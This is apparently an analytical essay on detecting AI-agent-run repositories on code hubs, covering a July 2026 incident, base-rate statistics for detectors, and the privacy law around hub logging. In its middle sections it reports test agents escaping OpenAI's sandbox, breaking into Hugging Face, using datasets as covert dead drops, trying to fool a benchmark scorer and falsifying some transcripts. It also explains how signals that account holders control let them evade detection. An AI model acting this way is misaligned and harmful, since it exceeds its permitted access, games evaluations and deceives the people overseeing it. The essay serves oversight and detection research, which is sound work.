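| River gauge with a web page that plots its readings | Every six hours | Shortly after each upload |
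| An agent's notes | During each session | At the start of the next session |

The order of reads and writes might rule out some of these. For example, a test pipeline reads its own file almost at once, while an agent's notes could go unread for days. But a researcher who saves results on Friday and loads them on Monday would leave the same log as an agent that stopped on Friday and restarted on Monday.

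The search would return many of these, because most models have one contributor and most repositories get few visitors or none. It would be more useful for checking a repository that the hub already suspected. If the logs showed forty unrelated readers, the repository would be unlikely to be one agent's private store.

### Dormant repositories and deleted logs

Access logs matter most for a dormant dead drop. After its files are uploaded, the log entry from a rare read may be the only new record of activity, and the hub may delete that entry before anyone looks for it.

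Suppose that a hub deletes log entries after 90 days, and that an agent uploads files on 1 March and stops. A new session downloads them on 1 September. The hub deleted the upload's log entries on 30 May, so it can't compare the IP addresses used for the upload and the download. The commit history still shows the commit's date, and the hub still knows which account owns the repository. But if the new session didn't use a token, nothing links the download to that account. The hub deletes the download's log entry on 30 November.

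This log never holds both ends of the exchange at the same time. To match the two addresses, the hub would have to keep its entries for at least 184 days, or for a full year if an agent read the repository only once a year. Keeping entries longer would reduce privacy, because the same log records everyone else's visits. A hub could limit that harm by keeping only a short summary for each repository, such as the address that last wrote to it.

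The public download count can't replace the logs. The 30-day figure would go from zero to one in September and back to zero in October. The lifetime figure would rise by one and stay there unless the hub revised it, but it wouldn't show when the read happened.

Even a complete log would include many innocent reads, because search engines, malware scanners and curious students also open old repositories. If one of them visited each of the hub's 2.96 million models once a year, it would add about 8,100 reads a day to the log. A lone read would deserve attention if it used the same token as the original upload, or if the same client then began uploading new files.

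### How the agents got into Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Tens of thousands of agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep programs away from other systems.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining its records. They report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a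 way to cheat.

The agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. They then took control of a third party's sandbox, a service for running code, and used it as a base. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others.

Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that people upload, for example to display their contents. On 11 July the agents uploaded malicious datasets that made these servers first disclose private data and later run the agents' code. The agents used stolen credentials to move further into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

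Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. They also read records about searches on the dataset server, so the intrusion exposed some of the hub's own activity metadata.

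### The datasets used as dead drops

The agents' code inside Hugging Face got its results out by sending them through the hub's API to datasets that the agents controlled, which the agents then read from the outside sandbox. Hugging Face described this method in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reproduced the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

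The two ends never had to connect directly, and the method used an ordinary feature of the site. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of the timeline by the IT company noze, adds that the agents hid compressed data in the datasets' commits and branches. The agents also used public text-sharing and file-sharing sites. noze points out that these sites have good reputations, so traffic to them doesn't trigger the usual warnings about suspicious addresses.

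HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found two of the repositories during the incident, both of them public. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the company's software listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510. The objects included attack tools, command output, stolen files and working passwords. The first upload came at about 17:02 UTC on 11 July and the last a little over eight and a half hours later, so the uploads covered about 8% of the campaign's duration.

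HiddenLayer's discovery also shows that a search for public repositories with exactly one reader could miss dead drops like these. At least one unrelated party was reading the two repositories while they were in use: HiddenLayer's software visited them, and Hugging Face sent their files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers can retrieve them.

### What raised the alarm

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company first noticed the attack through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Security software on a large site constantly produces alerts, most of them harmless. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort them, and a combination of several alerts exposed the break-in.

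Hugging Face was late to combine these signals. The agents entered the production servers on Saturday 11 July, and the disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". According to noze, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face had given the alerts too low a priority, and nobody combined them while the attack was under way. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

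In extracts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says the difficulty was the volume of activity. Most of what the agents tried failed, and the few steps that worked were hidden among thousands of failures across several systems. None of this depended on a dataset's likes, download count or commit regularity.

### Where the 17,613 actions came from

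Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions by the agents and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The first action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up communication |
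| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source-code systems |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and removing traces |

Some news reports placed all these actions within two and a half days. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent two and a half of those inside Hugging Face.

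The count of 17,613 actions overstates what Hugging Face's own logs could have shown. The agents took 4,914 of those actions (28%) on 9 and 10 July, before they entered the production servers, and many of these would have left no entry in the company's logs. Hugging Face knows about them because its staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox while trying to stop the attack, which a hub can't usually expect to do. The staff then matched the agents' logs with records from the dataset-processing servers and the API.

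Logs from a machine that an agent controls also need checking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in this incident had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained a false entry, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. These were OpenAI's transcripts, not the logs that Hugging Face recovered, and the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer rather than a human investigator. But the same trick could mislead an investigator who had no second record to check the logs against.

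Much of the traffic was also encoded. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, and Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. One advantage of activity metadata is that encoding a file hides its contents, but the hub still records when the file arrived, how large it was and which account sent it.

### Would the datasets have stood out?

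HiddenLayer's figures make it possible to try the earlier signals on the two dead drops it found.

If each object was a separate upload, the two dataset repositories together received one every 57 seconds, or about 32 an hour each. That is faster than CommitScheduler's default setting allows, but a training run that saves its progress at every step can be faster still. An observer could have concluded from the rate that a program was uploading to the repositories, but little more.

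The time of day would have been misleading. The uploads lasted eight and a half hours, from 10:01 a.m. to 6:38 p.m. California time, which left plenty of time for sleep. An investigator with only these times might have guessed that the uploads came from a programmer in San Francisco working on a Saturday.

Lack of engagement wouldn't have helped reveal the agents either. If the agents had created the datasets for the attack, the datasets were at most a few days old, and almost no dataset has likes at that age.

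The download count might even have made the datasets look popular. If all the agents' reads came through the outside sandbox, and it had one IP address, the five-minute rule would have made hundreds of agents look like one visitor, but it would still have allowed up to about 100 downloads of each dataset over the eight and a half hours. In 2023, most datasets had no downloads in a month.

The uploads' origin would have been a better clue, because they came from code running on Hugging Face's own dataset-processing servers, which should rarely need to send files to a stranger's repository. A rule that flagged such uploads might have caught the dead drops quickly. It would need exceptions for legitimate programs that Hugging Face runs on its own machines, such as Spaces that save their visitors' feedback to a dataset. It would also rely on internal Hugging Face data that outsiders can't see,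 and it would catch only agents that had already broken in, not one that stored its notes from a rented machine.

HiddenLayer found two of the datasets using only publicly accessible sources, but its post doesn't explain what led its monitoring to them. The files contained attack tools and stolen credentials, which a threat-intelligence company would be looking for anyway, so the discovery isn't evidence that timing or downloads would have been enough to find them.

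Activity metadata alone would therefore probably have shown only that the two datasets were among many new, busy repositories that programs were writing to. After the discovery, however, HiddenLayer used the upload times to put the files in order and match them to stages of the attack.

### An agent with no known owner

On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from beginning to end, but that it didn't know which model the system used. The company's evidence was many thousands of actions, carried out at machine speed from a large number of short-lived sandboxes. It could also read the commands, which a repository's public activity doesn't show.

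It took longer to find out whose agents they were, and Hugging Face shut them out without knowing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert about unusual account activity followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, it learned that they had already been revoked.

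Hugging Face's disclosure wrongly suggested that the model was either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available one without safeguards. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI itself had turned off the safeguards.

The records also didn't make clear how many agents there were. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "an autonomous AI agent", while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. HiddenLayer noticed that the intruder kept repeating itself and had built the same tool for logging in to Hugging Face's systems at least three times. HiddenLayer suggested several explanations, including poor memory and many copies of a model working in parallel. Given the count of 700, parallel copies are at least part of the explanation, but HiddenLayer couldn't have established that from the files.

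An account's owner may also have nothing to do with what the account does. The agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found online, and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that they used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. If an agent sets up a dead drop with a stolen token, the account's age, profile and earlier work all belong to a real person, so an investigator who checked them would find good evidence of a human owner.

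Hugging Face later stated that no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's records confirm this, but Hugging Face's own logs couldn't show whether anyone was supervising the agents.

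## False alarms when the target is rare

Hugging Face investigated its intruders because its own alarms had gone off. Someone who searches a whole hub for agent-run repositories has no alarm to start from, and almost none of the repositories they examine will be agent-run. Even a test that rarely makes mistakes could produce a thousand false alarms for each agent-run repository it finds. Searches of whole hubs have worked for malware and fake stars, but those investigators already knew what pattern to look for.

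### Precision, worked through

This example uses invented numbers because nobody knows how many repositories unsupervised agents run. Suppose a hub has 3,000,000 repositories and such agents run 30 of them, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A test flags 90% of the agents' repositories (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-positive rate).

The test flags 27 of the 30 agent-run repositories. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 2,999,970, or about 30,000. Agents therefore run only 27 of the roughly 30,027 flagged repositories, a precision of 0.09%.

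The same calculation works for any hub. With N repositories, a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, there are N × b × d true flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the first by the second removes N:

true flags ÷ false flags = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [d ÷ f]

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The first bracket is the odds that a repository is agent-run before anyone tests it, here 1 to 99,999. The second is the likelihood ratio, 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, which means the test is 90 times as likely to flag an agent-run repository as an ordinary one. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 1,111 that a flagged repository is agent-run.

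For a flagged repository to have even odds of being run by an agent, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000. A test that caught 90% of the agents' repositories could wrongly flag only 0.0009% of the others, or 27 repositories across the hub.

It would also be hard to show that a test was that good. By a common rule of thumb, if a test makes no false flags on n innocent cases, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. To be confident of a rate below 0.0009%, an investigator would need to test about 333,000 repositories known to be innocent and get no false flags. The test set for BIMBAS, the bot classifier that uses only activity, contained 446 people, so even no false flags would have shown only that the rate was probably below 0.7%.

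Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. If the test in the example caught all 30 agent-run repositories, it would produce three more true flags, and precision would rise only to 0.1%. Halving the false-positive rate would remove 15,000 false flags and nearly double the precision.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Its example is a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. If the software flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms.

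The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the least certain number in the example. The table uses the same test throughout and varies only how many of the 3,000,000 repositories are run by unsupervised agents.

| Agent-run repositories | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 30,000 | 0.09% |
| 300 | 270 | 29,997 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 29,970 | 8% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 29,700 | 48% |

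If agents ran 1% of the hub, the test would be quite useful. But an investigator couldn't easily tell from the results which row applied, because the first two rows differ by fewer than 250 flags in 30,000, and a small error in the estimated false-positive rate would hide that difference.

A repository that the test doesn't flag is very unlikely to be agent-run, but this was already true before the test. The chance falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 990,000.

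### Hours of checking

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, one analyst would need about 2,500 hours to review the 30,027 flagged repositories. That is more than a year of full-time work, or about 93 hours for each agent-run repository found.

Hugging Face also gains some 6,600 repositories a day, and the same test would flag about 66 of them. The reviewer would need five and a half hours every day to check them. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the reviewer would find an agent's repository about once every 17 days.

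The people who run hubs have much less time than this. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed an outside security researcher and two members of the team that maintains PyPI, the main hub for Python packages. An administrator would spend about a minute on each alert and about 20 minutes a week in total. At that rate, one administrator would need about 29 years to check 30,027 flags.

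PyPI introduced automatic malware checks in 2020, and its administrators switched them off two years later. They told Vu and colleagues that even a false-positive rate of 0.01% was too high, and that they wanted 0.001% at most. The three tools Vu and colleagues tested, including PyPI's own, flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages.

PyPI's problem is also easier. Its administrators were removing about 20 malicious packages a week out of 20,000 new releases, so malware was about a hundred times more common there than agent-run repositories are in the example. A reviewer can usually confirm malware by reading the code. But an unsupervised agent's repository may contain nothing harmful, and the reviewer can't tell from its files whether a person checks on the agent. The reviewer might have to write to the owner and wait for an answer, so 2,500 hours is probably far too low.

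### Signals that occur together

The signals in a repository's activity aren't independent, so an investigator can't combine weak ones by multiplying their likelihood ratios. A pipeline that uploads on a schedule, for example, almost always uses the API, and people rarely leave likes or comments on its output. Five independent signals with a ratio of 10 each would give a combined ratio of 100,000, but signals that overlap like these would probably give less.

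In a second invented example, 2% of 3,000,000 innocent repositories receive uploads on a regular schedule, 30% receive them through the API, and 90% have no engagement. This example generously assumes that every agent-run repository shows all three signals. The likelihood ratios are 50 for the schedule, 3.3 for the API and 1.1 for the lack of engagement, which multiply to 185.

Now suppose that among the innocent repositories with scheduled uploads, 95% use the API, and 95% of those have no engagement. The table shows how many innocent repositories remain as the investigator adds each signal.

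| Innocent repositories that remain | If the signals were independent | If they occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled uploads | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Also through the API | 18,000 | 57,000 |
| Also no engagement | 16,200 | 54,150 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 185 | 55 |

The schedule alone had a ratio of 50, and adding the other two signals raised it only to 55. An investigator who multiplied the separate ratios would think the evidence was more than three times as strong as it is.

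The correct method still multiplies, but it measures each new signal only among repositories that already show the earlier ones. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they combine tests for one disease. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* says that applying the formula for independent tests to dependent ones leads to incorrect inferences. According to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, repeating a weak test can eventually identify even a rare disease, but only if the results are independent of one another both among patients with the disease and among those without it.

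A useful extra signal would therefore be one that ordinary schedules don't produce, such as the July 2026 uploads from inside Hugging Face's own servers.

### Two searches that worked

A narrow enough pattern can still work across a whole hub, because the false-positive rate may be tiny if almost no ordinary repository matches it. Investigators have found thousands of repositories this way.

*How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes a search that began with two repositories found by chance. Both were copies of other people's projects, with one extra commit that put a link in the readme to a zip archive containing a Trojan. Orchid saw that every few hours the latest commit disappeared and an identical one replaced it.

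GitHub has about 500 million repositories and allows 5,000 requests an hour with one token, so requesting each repository once would have taken more than eleven years. Orchid instead downloaded five days of public events, including 16 million pushes, from GH Archive and looked for repositories that changed between two and ten times every ten hours. Only 14 repositories remained after further filters.

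While rechecking those 14, Orchid noticed that they had all last changed 20 hours earlier, so the interval in the filter was wrong. A new filter for repositories with one to 24 updates every 24 hours found 40,000. About 10,000 of them matched the full pattern, and Orchid reports that each contained a Trojan.

The number is plausible because the security company Island has published a similar one. Its *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from about 6,600 profiles. The archives Island describes are structured much like Orchid's, so this is probably the same campaign.

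Timing narrowed Orchid's search from 500 million repositories to 40,000, or one in 12,500. But three quarters of those didn't match the pattern, and Orchid could separate them only by going beyond activity metadata to content, checking which files had changed and what the readme linked to.

An agent that saved its notes every day would be among the other 30,000 repositories. If 30 of those belonged to unsupervised agents (another invented figure), that would be one in 1,000, and no marker like a link to a zip archive would distinguish them.

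The content alone may even have been enough. Orchid mentions another article whose author found such repositories by searching readmes for the archives' usual file name. Some of the repositories hadn't changed in six months, so a search for frequent pushes would have missed them.

The second search looked for fake stars. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a program called StarScout to find repositories whose owners had apparently bought stars. The latest version of the paper, published in April 2026, covers events from July 2019 to December 2024, including 326 million stars. StarScout looks for two signatures:

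- **Low activity.** An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same group of at least 10 repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days.

Real users can match either signature by accident, and fake accounts also star popular projects that never paid them. StarScout therefore keeps only repositories that had at least one month with more than 50 suspected fake stars, where these made up more than half of that month's stars and more than 10% of the repository's total. The signatures identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars, and 18,617 repositories passed the filter.

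He and colleagues had no complete list of fake stars to test against, so they checked StarScout's results in two ways. They ran it on a malware campaign that other researchers had already documented, and it found 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts. They also found that about 90% of the repositories it flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars.

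The second check is indirect, because GitHub also deletes repositories for other reasons, such as copyright violations. But it shows how much the final filter mattered. Only 14% of all the repositories flagged by the low-activity signature had disappeared, compared with 79% of those left after the filter.

He and colleagues write that StarScout's evidence isn't enough to justify removing a repository or an account. Removal would usually require private records such as IP addresses. They add that even if StarScout were 99% precise, about 180 of the repositories on its list would be innocent. For this reason, they avoided naming individual repositories unless these were obviously malicious.

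### Why there is no pattern to search for

Orchid had two confirmed examples before writing any code, and the 14 results from the first attempt showed that the filter was wrong. He and colleagues had a documented campaign to test against. But nobody has published a confirmed example of a quiet repository that an unsupervised agent uses to store its own files. If a search for such repositories returned 14 results, the investigator couldn't tell whether the search had found nearly all of them, missed thousands, or returned only false alarms, such as river gauge repositories.

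The patterns also came from the wrongdoing itself. A merchant who sells stars must deliver them on time, so many accounts act together. The malware campaign had to lead people to an archive, so its readmes linked to one. An agent that stores notes needs only to upload files and read them back, which is ordinary use of a hub.

Fake stars weren't rare either, at least among the repositories worth checking. He et al. identified fake-star campaigns in nearly 17% of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars in July 2024. At that base rate, about one in six, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 is enough to make a campaign as likely as not.

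Malware is fairly rare on PyPI, but researchers have still scanned for it successfully. *MalGuard* (2025) ran its detector on all 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks. It flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Most of the other 31 were demonstrations that users had uploaded as tests. The detector's precision was 78%, and its false-positive rate was about 0.05%. But MalGuard examines a package's code, and an investigator with only activity metadata has nothing similar to examine.

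Schneier's *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* lists three conditions under which searching large amounts of data for wrongdoers works best: a well-defined profile, a reasonable number of cases a year, and false alarms with minor consequences. Credit-card fraud meets all three. Unsupervised agents have no well-defined profile, the number of cases is unknown, and a false alarm means that someone investigates a repository no agent runs, such as a student's backup.

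If someone confirmed one agent-run storage repository, and many agents used the same software to save their files, that software might leave a recognisable combination of intervals, file sizes and commit messages. Searching for that combination could then find other repositories that used the software. It would also find repositories where people supervised the software, and these might be most of the results.

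### Ranking a short list

The test is much more precise when an investigator already has another reason to suspect particular repositories. Suppose people have reported 200 accounts for sending strange automated emails, and unsupervised agents run 10 of them. With the same likelihood ratio of 90, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 90:19, which is a precision of 83%. The test would flag nine of the agents' accounts and about two of the other 190, and one person could check all eleven in an hour.

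A positive result is now more likely to be correct, even though the test has not improved, mostly because the emails raised the base rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20.

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) show that a detector of malicious Python packages needs different settings for all of PyPI and for a single company. For all of PyPI, they tuned the detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Over 37 days and 91,949 packages, it averaged 2.48 malicious packages found and 2.18 false alarms a day. For a company that wanted to check only the 1,596 packages it used, they set the rate at 10%, which produced only 1.24 false alarms a day. That setting would have produced nearly 250 a day on all of PyPI.

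However, the 83% assumes that the test works as well on the short list as on the whole hub, which may not be true. If the reported accounts all send automated emails, many of them probably upload automatically too. Suppose the test wrongly flagged 30% of the innocent accounts on the list instead of 1%. It would then flag 57 of them along with nine of the agents' accounts, and precision would fall to 14%. This is the problem of dependent signals again, because ordinary automation may both get an account reported and cause the test to flag it.

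A precision of 14% would still help an investigator decide which accounts to check first. About one in seven flagged accounts would be an agent, compared with about one in 20 across the whole list. An investigator who only wants an order doesn't need a cut-off, and placing a repository near the top of the list doesn't amount to claiming that an agent runs it.

Writers on counterterrorism have had a similar argument. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed a need for better information about specific suspects, and they saw little use in searching whole populations for patterns. Taipale (2007) replied, in testimony to the US Senate, that the contrast between these two approaches was generally false.

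Orchid's search partly supports Taipale because it used two suspects to identify a pattern and then looked for that pattern across the whole hub, but it needed the suspects first.

### Signals that the account holder controls

All these calculations assume a fixed detection rate. The rate may fall once people know what a search looks for, because account holders control many of the relevant fields, including commit dates, messages and the upload schedule. He et al. note that people who fake activity on social networks have repeatedly changed their behaviour to evade detectors that once worked well, and call this a never-ending arms race.

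The false-positive rate wouldn't fall with the detection rate. Students and hydrologists have no reason to change how they upload files, so the test would keep flagging them. If the detection rate in the first example dropped from 90% to 9%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 90 to 9. The reviewer would still have about 30,000 false flags to check, but would find only about three agents' repositories instead of 27.

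Publishing a signature can therefore help attackers as well as the researchers who need its details to check a result. Anyone can repeat Orchid's search with its published script, but the people behind the malware can read the script too. PyPI's administrators told Vu and colleagues that they had little interest in competing with sophisticated attackers, and wanted automatic checks only for frequent, low-effort attacks. A similarly modest search for AI agents might still find those that nobody is trying to hide, such as an agent whose owner has forgotten about it.

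The account holder can't edit the records that the hub's own servers make, so these should keep more of their value after a search becomes public. Many of them are visible only to the hub, which collects them about everybody.

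## The privacy cost of hub-side logging

The evidence that a person runs an account is largely a record of when that person sleeps, where they connect from and whom they talk to. To get better at telling people from unsupervised agents, a hub would therefore have to collect more information about people. A log that could show that a student is not a machine would also show when the student went to bed, while the river gauge's log reveals almost nothing about the hydrologist.

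European law lets hubs keep security logs, but it gives much weaker support to permanently searching everyone's activity for agents that may have done nothing wrong. Some less intrusive designs would keep part of the signal but miss most agents that cause no trouble.

### A week of push times

A hypothetical developer, quietfern, keeps their computer set to universal time (UTC) so that their commits don't show their local time zone. This doesn't hide when they push. nicholasjohnson.ch's *Git Privacy* notes that some hubs log or publish the times when commits arrive, and GitHub does both. Here is an invented winter week.

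| Day | Pushes (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Sunday | 17:40, 18:25, 20:10 |
| Monday | 17:35, 19:50 |
| Tuesday | 18:05, 20:20 |
| Wednesday | 17:50, 19:15, 20:05 |
| Thursday | 18:10, 20:15 |
| Friday | 07:20, 09:05, 10:40 |
| Saturday | 17:10, 19:30 |

Quietfern never pushes between 20:20 and 07:20, so their night probably falls within those hours. If they live two hours ahead of UTC, they push in the evening from Sunday to Thursday and start at about nine on Friday morning. That suggests they have a daytime job from Sunday to Thursday and live in a country where the weekend is Friday and Saturday. If the repository belongs to a company, the observer may also have discovered a second job that quietfern's main employer doesn't know about.

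There is also a 30.5-hour gap from Friday midday to Saturday evening. Quietfern could be an Israeli who keeps the Jewish Sabbath, as an observer might conclude, or equally an Egyptian who spends Saturdays with their children, because Egypt has the same winter time and weekend.

With a longer record, the observer could settle the matter by checking whether the account stops pushing on Yom Kippur or on Eid al-Fitr. The two countries also change their clocks on different days, so the observer could check the date in spring when the pushes move an hour earlier in UTC. Compared with a week of push times, a year of them is much better evidence that a person runs the account, but it also reveals much more about that person's religion.

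The hub also knows roughly where quietfern connects from, which private repositories they read and who else reads them.

### Wrong guesses about Jia Tan

People have already tried this on a real account. In March 2024, programmers learned that someone using the name Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted the time zones on 690 of the account's commits. Of these, 676 had a time zone eight hours ahead of UTC, which fits China, and 14 had one two or three hours ahead.

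Colomar noticed that the 14 followed Israel's summer and winter time. He proposed that Jia Tan lived in China and worked for Israel, and that a government might look into flights between the two countries around those dates. Hess (2024) replied the same day that another maintainer, Lasse Collin, had handled many of the 14. Two days later, Colomar found that the account had re-applied some of Collin's commits with an option that copied Collin's times. Some of the times he had attributed to Jia Tan were therefore Collin's, and he called part of his evidence "a red herring".

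Jacob Bachmeyer, whose message Colomar quotes, ignored the time zones and looked only at when the commits occurred. About 85% fell in the five hours after noon UTC. Bachmeyer thought this looked like an office with a fixed closing time, but warned that it was probably a weak indicator with false positives. In China, those hours run from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., which would also suit a hobbyist with a day job. Bachmeyer also concluded from late commits on Friday nights that whoever ran the account wasn't an observant Jew.

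The timing may have been a real clue. Securelist, a security research site, points out that the malicious commits of February and March 2024 came at hours when the account wasn't normally active, and suggests that a second person may have used the account or that its owner was in a hurry. But researchers noticed this after they knew which commits were malicious.

Few people will object to strangers examining the Jia Tan account, because it belonged to an attacker. A search for unsupervised agents would apply the same analysis to millions of accounts, and nearly all its mistakes would affect innocent people.

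### Who bears the cost

Developers who use pseudonyms have the most obvious reason to worry. GitHub requires an email address but not a real name, so a person can publish code without telling anyone who they are. Some do this to avoid a stalker or an employer. nicholasjohnson.ch's guide describes a travelling programmer who hides their time zone so that strangers can't tell when they are away from home.

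Exact push times can be enough to identify a developer in a repressive state. Suppose that an internet provider records which of its million customers connect to GitHub, and that one in a hundred does so in any given minute. The public time of one push reduces the possible developers to about 10,000. Three pushes would leave one person if connections were independent. Because the same keen programmers are online every evening, the provider would need more pushes, but an active account may have hundreds. A developer using a VPN would be harder to find this way, but the hub's own log could still identify them if it linked a push to a login made from home without the VPN.

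A test that looks for regular sleep could flag people who keep odd hours, such as a nurse on rotating shifts or a parent with a new baby, who may have no regular night. To clear themselves, they might have to explain their health or family life to a stranger at the hub. People who work alone also have less evidence to offer, since they have no comments or reviews from colleagues to show that anyone knows them.

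Owners of private repositories have chosen not to be watched, at least by outsiders. GitHub promises in its *Terms of Service* to treat the contents of private repositories as confidential, and lists the circumstances in which staff may open them without consent, such as security work or a legal obligation. The record of who connected, when and from where falls under the privacy statement instead, and a search of activity metadata would use that record.

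### What European law allows

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers information about any person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An AI agent has no rights under it, but in practice a hub has to apply the rules to every account, because it doesn't know in advance which accounts belong to agents, and even an agent's account may contain data about its operator.

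IP addresses often count as personal data. In the leading case, Patrick Breyer asked a court to stop German federal websites he had visited from storing his address with the time of each visit. Many home connections receive a new address each time they go online, and only the internet provider knows which customer had it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) that such an address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help. German operators appeared to have such means, for example after a cyberattack.

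Breyer won that point but not the whole argument. Most German commentators read their national law as requiring websites to delete the data after each visit unless they needed it for billing. The court ruled that such a strict law was incompatible with EU rules, because a website may have a legitimate interest in defending itself, which must be weighed against the visitor's rights. It left the German courts to weigh the two in Breyer's case.

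The court applied an older directive, but Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR has much the same test. A company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, if the processing is necessary for that interest, and if the person's interests and rights don't override it. Under Recital 49 in the regulation's preamble, network security counts as such an interest if the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Its examples include stopping unauthorised access and the spread of malicious code.

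Tracing an intruder that uses stolen credentials clearly fits those examples. Searching for agents that quietly store their own notes is harder to justify, because those notes may not threaten the network at all. The balance also depends on how many people the search affects. In the last section's main example, the hub would wrongly flag about 1,100 repositories for each agent-run one it found.

Three other GDPR rules would affect a search like this:

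- **Limits on purpose and storage (Article 5).** A company must collect data for a stated purpose, avoid incompatible later uses, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The regulation gives no number of days. A hub that kept a year of download logs to catch an agent that reads its files annually would have to explain why everyone else's downloads should stay on record for a year.
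- **Sensitive data (Article 9).** The regulation generally forbids processing data that reveals religious beliefs or concerns health, with listed exceptions. A hub that stored "keeps the Sabbath" as evidence that quietfern is human would probably need one of them. Raw push times are less clear, since they reveal religion only to someone who looks for it.
- **Automated decisions (Article 22).** People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions needed for a contract, decisions that a law authorises, and explicit consent. Suspending a developer whose income depends on an account could well be significant enough. Where an exception applies, the person's safeguards may include human intervention, according to Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation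 to automated decision making, including profiling*. A reviewer who approved every flag without reading it would add little protection.

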